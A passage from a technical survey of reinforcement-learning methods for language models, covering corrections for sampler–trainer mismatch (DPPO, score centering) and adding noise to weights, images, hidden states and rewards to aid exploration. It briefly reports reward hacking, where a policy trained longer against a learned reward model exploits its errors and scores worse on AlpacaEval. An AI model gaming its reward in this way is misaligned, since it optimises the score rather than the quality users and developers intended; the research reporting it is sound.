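Training stayed stable with samples up to 128 steps old, but the speed gains levelled off at about 10 steps. The gains were largest for the long tasks with tools, where a synchronous system spends most of its time waiting for responses.

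### Limiting the change in probability

Because a token's ratio is a poor guide to how much probability has moved, Qi and colleagues replaced clipping with Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which measures the change directly:

D_t = |π_θ(a_t | s_t) − μ(a_t | s_t)|

It blocks a token only if D_t exceeds a limit δ and the ratio is above 1 for a good token or below 1 for a bad one. With δ = 0.15, it allows a token's probability to rise from 0.01% to 1% but not to fall from 99% to 80%, whereas PPO's clipping does the reverse. D_t is only a lower bound on the full change in the distribution, but tracking the 20 most probable tokens instead gave much the same results.

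Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 solvable problems, the same kind of set used in the work on BPCO. DPPO reached nearly full reward. Training with importance weighting but no trust region collapsed, and truncating the weights made it collapse sooner. The team traced the instability to at most 0.5% of updates, which lowered a token's probability by more than 50 percentage points after a bad response. Blocking only those updates kept training stable.

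The same experiment contradicted the earlier results for decoupled PPO. Many open-source programs recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training software and centre PPO's band on those. When Qi and colleagues did this with DPPO, the mismatch grew and training collapsed. A band around the recomputed policy limits only the latest updates, not the gap that already exists between the sampling and training software. In the video games, the gap came from staleness, and decoupling helped until the data were very old. The two results may concern different causes of mismatch, but they leave little reason to recompute probabilities for language models. Skipping that step also saves about a quarter of the training computation.

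DPPO is also the only one of these repairs for which there is a test against a learned reward in chat. On a Qwen model with four billion weights, DPPO reached a reward of 51.3 after 150 steps, compared with 36.7 for GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to general requests, the results at that point were:

| Model | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
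| Before training | 69.4% | 59.4% |
| GRPO | 72.2% | 77.1% |
| DPPO | 79.9% | 80.9% |

By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen to 70.3, but later checkpoints scored worse on AlpacaEval, a decline that Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. The better trust region helped the policy learn faster but did not correct the reward model's errors, so a developer who switches to such a method should probably stop training earlier.

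### Drift and score centering

Marek and Ryabinin asked why reinforcement learning is so sensitive to small numerical differences when supervised fine-tuning works well on text from entirely different models. Their answer is a bias in the update itself. Consider the next token after a given partial text, and let s̄ be the average of ∇log π_θ over the sampling policy's choices:

s̄ = Σ_a μ(a | s) ∇log π_θ(a | s)

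The expected update then splits into two parts:

E_μ[R ∇log π_θ] = E_μ[R] · s̄ + Cov_μ(R, ∇log π_θ)

The covariance is the useful part because it links tokens to rewards. The first part, drift, is zero if the sampling and current policies agree, since s̄ is then zero. Otherwise, it pulls the current policy towards the sampling policy whenever the expected reward is positive.

In the example of the two greetings, drift can cancel almost all of the useful part of the update. Suppose the policy gives "Hello" and "Hi" 50% each, but rounding errors in the generating software make that 48% and 52%. With rewards of 12 and 11, the useful part of the update is +0.25 towards "Hello", the better response. The average of ∇log π_θ is 0.48 × 0.5 − 0.52 × 0.5 = −0.02, and the average reward is 11.48, so drift is −0.23. More samples would not reduce this drift. It also continues after the update, because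 the generator receives the new weights and its rounding errors shift the probabilities again. Drift towards a fixed teacher does not cause this harm, because it stops when the model eventually matches the teacher.

Subtracting a baseline of 11.5 from the rewards would remove nearly all the drift in this one-token example. In a long response, a single baseline for the prompt is wrong at most positions, because the expected reward is above it when the partial answer is going well and below it after a mistake. Drift returns in both cases. An exact value function would remove the drift at every position, so PPO's critic could help in a way that GRPO's group average cannot fully match. However, real critics are inexact, and Marek and Ryabinin did not test one.

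Score centering removes drift without a critic by subtracting s̄ from each token's gradient:

R · [∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) − s̄]

In the example, this restores the full +0.25. Computing s̄ exactly requires the sampling policy's probability for every token in the vocabulary, and storing these probabilities would take 20 terabytes for one large batch. Storing only those of the 128 most probable tokens at each position, and filling in the rest from the training model, worked as well and added less than 1% to the running time.

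To bring out the differences in short runs, Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch deliberately severe. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion weights on mathematics while the generator ran at lower and lower precision. The table gives training accuracy at the end (the "cache" holds the generator's intermediate results for earlier tokens):

| Generator | No correction | Masking | Truncation | Score centering |
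|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 58% | similar | similar | similar |
| 8-bit with a 4-bit floating-point cache | collapsed | collapsed late | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers with a 4-bit integer cache | below 5% | below 5% | 12% | 30% |

On a smaller model, training with PPO's clipping did not collapse on samples up to 64 steps old, but it did when the generator used 8-bit integers. This result qualifies Schulman's remark. The ratio measures numerical error, but PPO's clipping was designed for changes that come from training, and it works poorly on errors that persist however the policy changes. When samples were stale, score centering worked best combined with truncation or masking, because it removes drift but still measures rewards on the old policy's text.

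Han and Hu found that when ratios are computed over whole sequences, score centering adds nothing to subtracting the group's average reward. Both are needed when token ratios have been capped or masked, because subtracting the average alone then leaves a bias.

DPPO did poorly in these tests. It collapsed at about steps 160, 80 and 20 as the artificial noise in the generator's weights increased, while truncation, which Qi and colleagues had found harmful, was among the best methods. Differences in set-up could explain the conflicting results. Qi and colleagues took four gradient steps per batch on long responses with ordinary rounding errors, so limiting the policy's movement mattered most. Marek and Ryabinin took one step per batch on short responses with a heavily distorted generator, where DPPO's uncapped ratios could become extreme. In practice, the mismatch is usually milder and training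 runs for thousands of steps, which neither experiment reproduces well. Another 2026 method smooths the ratio with learned perturbations inside the model.

A follow-up in November, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Score Centering*, found that score centering can still fail once the policy moves far from the sampling policy. The token advantages describe what happens if the old policy finishes the response, and the new policy may finish it differently. The follow-up therefore subtracts a penalty at every position:

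β · D_KL(π_θ(· | s) ‖ μ(· | s))

This penalty is separate from the one in RLHF because its reference is the model that generated the latest data, which changes whenever the generator receives new weights. Combined with truncation, the method scored highest on all six agent tasks, which cover online shopping, tool use, games and software development. On AppWorld, a test of tool use, it scored 14.3% higher than score centering without the penalty. On the game BabyAI, it scored 9.9 times as high as the strongest baseline, an asynchronous form of PPO's clipping, but that ratio mainly reflects how little the baseline learned.

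### Which repairs have faced a learned reward

| Method | Rewards in these tests |
|---|---|
| One-step asynchronous training with online DPO | learned reward model; verifiable |
| DPPO | learned reward model; verifiable |
| Decoupled PPO | scores of video games |
| Truncation, masking, GSPO and CISPO, as others tested them | verifiable only |
| VCPO | verifiable only |
| Score centering | verifiable only |
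| Regularized score centering | mathematics and agent tasks, no chat |

Chat responses are usually much shorter than reasoning or agent runs, so fewer ratios are multiplied together. But a reward model's scores can be shifted by any constant, and drift grows with the average reward, so a chat trainer that caps its ratios depends more on a good baseline than one that uses rewards of 0 and 1. None of these studies measured drift with a learned reward model, and the asynchronous chatbot that matched its synchronous counterpart was trained on responses from a model only one step behind.

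## Adding noise to escape poor local optima (2017 to 2026)

Most work on mismatch is meant to keep the sampling model close to the model being trained. Some researchers deliberately make the sampling model different by adding random noise to its weights or inputs. Others add noise to the rewards or to the network's internal signals. Both groups hope the noise will lead training to good answers it would otherwise miss.

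### Narrow policies and flat rewards

A policy can learn only from responses it samples. In the greetings example, "Hello" scores 2.0 and "Hi" scores 1.0. Suppose "Welcome" would score 3.0, but the policy writes it only once in 10,000 responses. A group of 16 responses has a 0.16% chance of including it. If the group doesn't include it, the update makes "Hello" more likely, and "Welcome" usually becomes rarer. The policy settles on an adequate kind of answer because it no longer samples better ones. Researchers call this a poor local optimum.

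In the strict mathematical sense it isn't one. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and the policy turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax function. The exact gradient for the score of response y is then

π_θ(y | x) · [R(x, y) − J(θ)]

If the average reward J is close to 2, the gradient for "Welcome" is about 0.0001. Because the gradient is positive, training with unlimited samples would eventually find the better answer. But real training has limited samples, and entropy collapse makes the probability of "Welcome", and therefore its gradient, even smaller.

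A flat region is a different problem. There the policy may write varied responses, but the reward barely distinguishes between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes a time of at least the order of

Var(r)^(−1/3)

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward model's scores over the starting policy's own responses. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer.

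An accurate reward model can still produce almost no gradient, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on the gaps between them. For example, a reward model that gives every good answer 0.501 and every bad one 0.500 ranks them perfectly. Razin and colleagues proved that learning from such a model can be arbitrarily slower than learning from a much less accurate one with larger gaps. The same reward model can also separate one policy's typical answers well but score another's almost alike. The proofs assume exact gradients, and some assume a separate parameter for every response, but experimental results with language models of up to eight billion parameters were consistent with them.

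A policy that always writes the same answer gets the same reward every time, so it can look like a policy in a flat region, where different responses get the same reward. The narrow policy needs new responses, which random noise could supply. The policy in a flat region needs a reward that separates good responses from bad ones among those it already produces, and noise cannot provide that.

### The randomness already present

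PPO training is random even without added noise, because it samples every token from the model's output distribution and shuffles each batch into minibatches. PPO's 2017 objective included an optional entropy bonus, and the KL penalty in RLHF also contains one.

The simplest way to get more variety is to raise the sampling temperature T, which changes the probabilities to

π_T(a | s) ∝ π_θ(a | s)^(1/T)

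Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5 changes token probabilities of 90% and 10% to 81% and 19%. A higher temperature never changes which token is most likely. It also acts on each token separately, so a long response accumulates many unrelated deviations. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, found that training temperatures above 1.5 made a model worse at mathematics.

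An entropy bonus has a similar weakness, because it rewards uncertainty whether or not the alternatives are good. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) compared an entropy bonus with ordinary GRPO on mathematics problems. Late in training, responses with the bonus were still well formed, but more of them were wrong.

The newer methods differ in where they add noise, and this determines whether the noise can directly produce new kinds of response:

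| Noise added to | When it acts | Effect on the responses sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | sampling | direct |
| Weights, through rounding | sampling and updating | direct |
| Input images | sampling | direct |
| Hidden states (the network's internal signals) | updating | only through later updates |
| Rewards | scoring | only through later updates |

### Noise in the weights

Parameter noise replaces the policy's weights with a randomly shifted copy before it writes anything:

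θ̃ = θ + ε, where ε is drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Parameter noise shifts each weight by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. The model uses the same shifted weights for the whole response, so the same deviation affects every token. In a robot, this produces one unusual strategy from start to finish, whereas adding noise to each movement only makes the robot jitter.

Plappert and colleagues and Fortunato and colleagues brought weight noise to deep reinforcement learning in 2017 and 2018, testing it on games and simulated robots. Fortunato's version also learned how much noise to add. *Combine PPO with NES to Improve Exploration* (Li, Yang and Li, 2019) added learned weight noise to PPO. In one test, an agent had to roll a ball into a square without falling off a platform. The agent trained with ordinary PPO sometimes hesitated near the square without touching it, and one trained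 with noise reached the target score sooner. This is weak evidence because the tasks were tiny and each score came from a single trained model.

Bai and colleagues' method, PSN-RLVR, adds fixed-size noise to the weights of a language model trained with GRPO. The noisy model generates the responses, but training updates the original weights, so the method corrects for the difference with truncated importance ratios. This correction raised one of the main scores from 74.3% to 76.9%.

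That score is pass@256, the share of problems for which at least one of 256 responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For a Qwen model with seven billion weights, the averages over five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Training | Pass@2 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.7% | 74.7% |
| Fixed weight noise | 43.6% | 77.1% |
| Adaptive weight noise | 44.1% | 79.5% |

The adaptive version first samples two trial responses from the unperturbed model. It increases σ if the responses are similar and the model is confident, and reduces σ otherwise. This slowed training by about 8%.

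The largest gain over a tuned sampling temperature came on the 2024 AIME, where fixed noise raised pass@256 from 72.7% to 81.6%, a difference of fewer than three of the benchmark's 30 problems. More noise generally improved the best of many attempts but worsened the typical attempt. On a smaller Qwen model, noise raised average pass@256 from 72.0% to 72.5% but lowered pass@1 from 33.8% to 31.9%.

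Bai and colleagues also looked at AIME problems that the original model had failed 300 times and the noise-trained model solved at least once. With help from Google's Gemini, they found that the successful solutions usually used an approach that did not appear in the original model's attempts. This is suggestive, but a correct solution is likely to differ from 300 failed ones whatever training method produced it.

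### Learning how much noise each weight can take

Equal noise for every weight ignores the fact that some weights matter far more than others. Venkatkrishna and colleagues used an optimizer called IVON, which learns a distribution over the weights in place of a single value for each. It samples a model as

θ̂ = m + σ ⊙ z, with σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ))

where m holds the average weights, z is standard normal noise, and ⊙ multiplies the two weight by weight. The quantity h estimates how sharply the loss curves as each weight changes, and δ is a small constant that comes from weight decay. A weight with high curvature gets little noise. The developer sets the overall level through λ, and raising λ tenfold cuts the noise to about a third.

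They tried three ways to use the sampled models, always with 16 responses per prompt. B3PO samples one model per training step, which writes all the responses. M3PO samples four models and computes advantages separately for each one's four responses. C3PO also samples four models, but puts their responses in a single group, so the advantages compare responses from different models. The table gives average pass@1 over six mathematics benchmarks:

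| Training | OLMo 3, 7 billion weights | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.0% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 42.4% | 43.0% |
| GRPO with adaptive temperature | 41.5% | 45.8% |
| B3PO | 42.7% | 46.2% |
| M3PO | 43.2% | 46.4% |
| C3PO | 44.0% | 46.9% |

The standard errors are between 0.3 and 0.5 points, so B3PO and GRPO are about equal on OLMo. C3PO's lead of 1.0 to 1.5 points is more convincing and held up across three training seeds. On programming problems, C3PO scored 15.2% and GRPO 13.8%.

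This study also gives the most direct evidence that noise finds answers that ordinary sampling misses. During training, Venkatkrishna and colleagues counted the prompts for which a noisy method found a correct answer and GRPO found none, then subtracted the reverse cases. This difference stayed positive throughout training for M3PO and C3PO. B3PO's advantage faded, and the temperature method lost more prompts than it gained.

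These gains depended on learning the noise. When the team replaced the learned noise with equal noise of the same overall size, C3PO fell below GRPO. The amount of noise also mattered. C3PO collapsed completely with λ ten times lower, and scored 41.4% on OLMo with λ ten times higher. To train stably, C3PO needed a mask on extreme whole-sequence importance ratios. M3PO and C3PO took about 1.5 times as long to run as GRPO because the software had to keep loading new weights.

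### Noise from rounding

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory and speeds up text generation. It also shifts each weight by a rounding error, Q(θ) − θ. Researchers at NVIDIA and several universities argue in *QeRL* (2025) that this error makes the policy less certain of its next token and so helps it explore.

In the experiments with score centering, generating text at low precision while training at higher precision made training collapse. QeRL instead uses the same four-bit weights for both. It freezes these weights and trains only a small set of added matrices, a technique called LoRA.

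Rounding errors never change, so the method also injects fresh random noise, which it reduces over K stages:

σ_k = σ_start · (σ_end/σ_start)^((k − 1)/(K − 1))

With ten stages, going from 0.05 to 0.0005 means reducing the noise by about 40% at each step. The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were:

| Weights during training | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
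| 16-bit, LoRA | 76.1% | 88.1% |
| 4-bit NF4, LoRA | 76.1% | 85.0% |
| 4-bit MXFP4, LoRA | 73.4% | 86.4% |
| 4-bit NVFP4, LoRA | 83.3% | 88.5% |
| 4-bit NVFP4, LoRA and added noise | 83.7% | 90.8% |
| 16-bit, all weights trained | 84.4% | 91.2% |

These figures don't show that rounding noise helps in general. All three four-bit formats introduce rounding errors, but only NVFP4 beat 16-bit training with LoRA. On harder mathematics, the added noise lowered the average score of a 7-billion-weight model from 37.0% to 36.4%, but raised that of a 14-billion-weight model from 40.5% to 42.0% and that of a 32-billion-weight model from 41.4% to 45.6%. The savings in memory and time are better established than the benefit to exploration. Four-bit weights used less than 40% as much memory as 16-bit weights, and training ran 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as 16-bit LoRA.

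### Noisy images

*NoisyGRPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested adding noise to the images given to models that answer questions about pictures. For each response, the method draws a noise level between 0 and 1 and adds that much random noise to the image. At 0 the image is clean, and at 1 almost nothing of it remains. Training then updates the policy as if the policy had seen the clean image.

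Adding this noise without changing anything else produced a worse model than ordinary GRPO did, probably because the importance ratio does not account for the noise. Both probabilities in the ratio are computed from the clean image, but the policy generated its response from a noisy one. If the noise hides a stop sign and the policy correctly guesses that one is there, the update reinforces guessing.

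The repair gives more credit to responses written from clearer images. It mixes the normalized reward r_s with a normalized measure of clarity r_n, based on 1 − n:

r̂ = r_s + w(r_n − r_s)

The weight w grows with the spread of the rewards in the group. With this change, a model with three billion parameters scored 58.2% on MMStar, a test of visual reasoning, compared with 54.5% for GRPO and 55.4% before training. The team chose its settings on MMStar, which inflates that result. On another test, MME-RealWorld-Lite, the model scored 44.0%, compared with 40.8% for GRPO and 42.1% before training.

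The gains may come more from the correction than from exploration. The correction makes the policy more likely to give answers based on what is visible in the picture, and text-only chat training has no equivalent measure of clarity.

### Noise inside the network

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation*, leave the sampling model alone. During the update, their method, ALP, adds noise to the hidden states that enter each layer of the network. The importance ratio becomes

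ρ_t = π_θ(a_t | s_t, δ_t) / μ(a_t | s_t)

where δ_t is the noise, whose size the method learns. Only the numerator is noisy. Huang and colleagues had turned off dropout in 2024 because that kind of noise disturbs PPO's ratios, whereas ALP disturbs them on purpose.

The aim is to keep the policy away from settings of its weights at which tiny numerical differences cause large changes in probability. Averaging over small disturbances favours weights that work well even when the hidden states shift a little. If ζ is the disturbance that the text-generation software causes and d is the dimension of the hidden states, the bound on the KL divergence between the noisy policy and the generator contains a term proportional to

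d · E‖ζ‖² / σ²

Doubling σ cuts this term to a quarter, but another term in the bound grows if the noise distorts the policy too much. The noise therefore has to be large enough to cover the mismatch without overwhelming the model's own predictions.

On five mathematics benchmarks, the best version of ALP averaged 37.9% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 35.8% for GRPO and 36.4% for the best masking method. With a seven-billion-parameter model that could also run Python code, ALP scored 50.5%, GRPO 46.6% and the best masking method 48.7%. Adding noise to all layers worked best in both settings. Adding it to only a few layers lowered the larger model's score to between 48.3% and 48.7%. With the smaller model, adding noise only to the final outputs helped least.

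ALP's policies also solved more problems within 16 to 256 attempts. But GRPO's reward collapsed late in the single-answer runs, so part of ALP's advantage there comes from avoiding that collapse. The results are good evidence that hidden-state noise stabilizes training, but weaker evidence that it helps a policy escape a local optimum.

### Random rewards

The boldest claim for noise concerns rewards. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReDit*, add a small random number to every reward before GRPO computes its advantages:

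r̃_i = r_i + ε_i

The noise is either uniform between −0.05 and 0.05 or normal with a standard deviation of about 0.03. They report that this matches GRPO's final performance in about 10% of the training steps. After 9,000 steps, the accuracy of Qwen models with seven billion weights was:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | Geometry3K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 39.0% | 40.4% |
| GRPO | 89.1% | 48.0% | 43.1% |
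| GRPO with normal reward noise | 90.8% | 52.6% | 44.7% |

The proposed explanation is that rewards of 0 and 1 often give a whole group the same reward, which leaves nothing to learn, and that noise restores a gradient. A calculation shows what kind of gradient this is. Suppose that all four responses in a group are wrong and the noise is +0.03, −0.01, −0.04 and +0.02. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.027, so GRPO's advantages are

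+1.10, −0.37, −1.46 and +0.73

These advantages are as large as those in a group with real differences, but their signs are random, so GRPO arbitrarily reinforces the first wrong answer and discourages the third. Making the noise 1,000 times smaller would not change the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation scales the noise back up.

The same noise hardly changes the advantages in a group with real differences in reward. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 become 1.03, −0.01, −0.04 and 1.02, and the advantages change from +1, −1, −1 and +1 to about +1.01, −0.97, −1.03 and +0.99. With GRPO, therefore, almost all of the noise's effect comes from groups that contain no information about what is correct.

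Wei and colleagues also argue from Razin's theorem that noise shortens the minimum training time by adding σ² to the reward variance. This doesn't follow, because the variance that helps is the kind that separates better responses from worse ones. The theorem is about exact gradients, and Wei and colleagues themselves prove that zero-mean noise leaves the expected gradient of the plain objective unchanged.

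Random updates could still move a policy out of a narrow pattern of behavior, so the measured gains may be real even if the explanation is wrong. But Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the same noise gives it advantages of only about 0.03 in an empty group. It still gained 1.6 points on GSM8K, almost as much as GRPO's 1.7. Either tiny random updates are enough, or differences between runs account for some of the gains. A noise level of 0.05 worked best, and 0.5 was too high.

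DAPO deals with empty groups more directly by discarding them and sampling other prompts until every group contains both right and wrong answers. Wei and colleagues report that reward noise outperformed this method in their tests.

### How clipping changes entropy

Clipping also affects the variety of a policy's outputs, even when rewards are random. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) analyzed a policy that receives random rewards, positive and negative equally often, in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. Without clipping, the updates that raise and lower a token's probability cancel on average. Once a token's probability ratio rises above the upper limit, clipping blocks further increases but not decreases, so the token's probability tends to fall back. Below the lower limit the reverse happens, and the probability tends to recover.

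The effect on entropy depends on which tokens cross the limits. For a small step, Park and colleagues derive a change in entropy proportional to

p_low · (S_low − H) − p_high · (S_high − H)

Here H is the current entropy, and p_low and p_high are the probabilities of drawing a token beyond the lower or upper limit. S_low and S_high are the averages of −log π_θ over those tokens, and −log π_θ is high when a token is rare.

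Language models put most of their probability on a few tokens, and rare tokens cross the limits more easily. If "Hi" rises from 8% to 10%, its ratio is 1.25, beyond the usual limit of 1.2, while the ratio for "Hello" falls only to 0.98. The entropy, which is the average of −log probability, is now 0.33, while the value for "Hi" is −log 0.1, or 2.3. The upper limit therefore acts on a token much rarer than average, pushing "Hi" back down and lowering the entropy. The lower limit protects rare tokens and raises the entropy.

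Adding noise to an empty group gives it random rewards. If training takes several steps per batch, clipping could turn the resulting random updates into a steady loss of variety, the opposite of what ReDit is meant to do. Park and colleagues report that random rewards tend to reduce entropy in many families of models. They connect this to an earlier finding that Qwen models can improve at mathematics when trained on random rewards. Wei's team knew of that finding and also tested Llama and Mistral models, which learned faster with noise too. This makes it less likely that a quirk of Qwen explains the faster learning, but a general loss of entropy still could.

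The analysis also suggests that a developer can preserve variety without adding noise by raising the upper limit, which lets the probabilities of rare but useful tokens grow faster, or by tightening the lower one. DAPO raises the upper limit. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, studied the effect on a Qwen model with eight billion weights. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 32.3% with a limit of 1.20 and 40.6% with 1.26, a substantial difference, although they call the effect marginal.

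The wider limit prevented entropy collapse, but entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80, then stayed high and unstable while accuracy stopped improving. The uncertain tokens at first included words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but later were mostly formulaic words such as "so" and "let", which suggests that high entropy does not prove useful exploration. Wu and colleagues traced most of the surge to responses with negative advantages. They replaced the group's average reward with a quantile, so that the policy learns only from correct answers on hard problems and only from wrong answers on easy ones.

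None of this applies to a developer who takes one step on each batch of fresh samples, since clipping then hardly ever acts.

### PPO and learned rewards

The experiments with noise in language models used GRPO or related algorithms, mostly with verifiable rewards. Applying their results to chat training with PPO is still an extrapolation. In the most relevant experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the automatic check with a reward model trained on human preferences and found that reward noise had no discernible effect on speed or final performance.

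That result fits the calculation above. A reward model rarely gives every response in a group the same score, so few groups lack a gradient and need noise to create one. PPO needs the noise even less, because its critic can provide a gradient when every response gets the same reward. If the critic predicts 0.3 and all responses get a reward of 0, each has a total advantage of −0.3.

The case for weight noise is stronger, since it can produce new responses regardless of where the reward comes from. But a chat user usually reads one answer, so a method that improves the best of 256 attempts while slightly worsening the first would be a poor choice. Wider exploration could also lead the policy to a reward model's errors sooner, as well as to better answers.

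Averaging weights is a way to widen the search without adding noise, and researchers have tested it with PPO and learned rewards. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* argues that the KL penalty confines the policy to a narrow region around one supervised model. Its method, SALSA, fine-tunes two supervised models independently and uses the average of their weights as the reference model. This moves the centre of the region that the KL penalty allows, so the policy can reach responses that the original penalty discouraged too strongly. In tests with Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the policy could move further from its reference model and consistently did better than with ordinary PPO.
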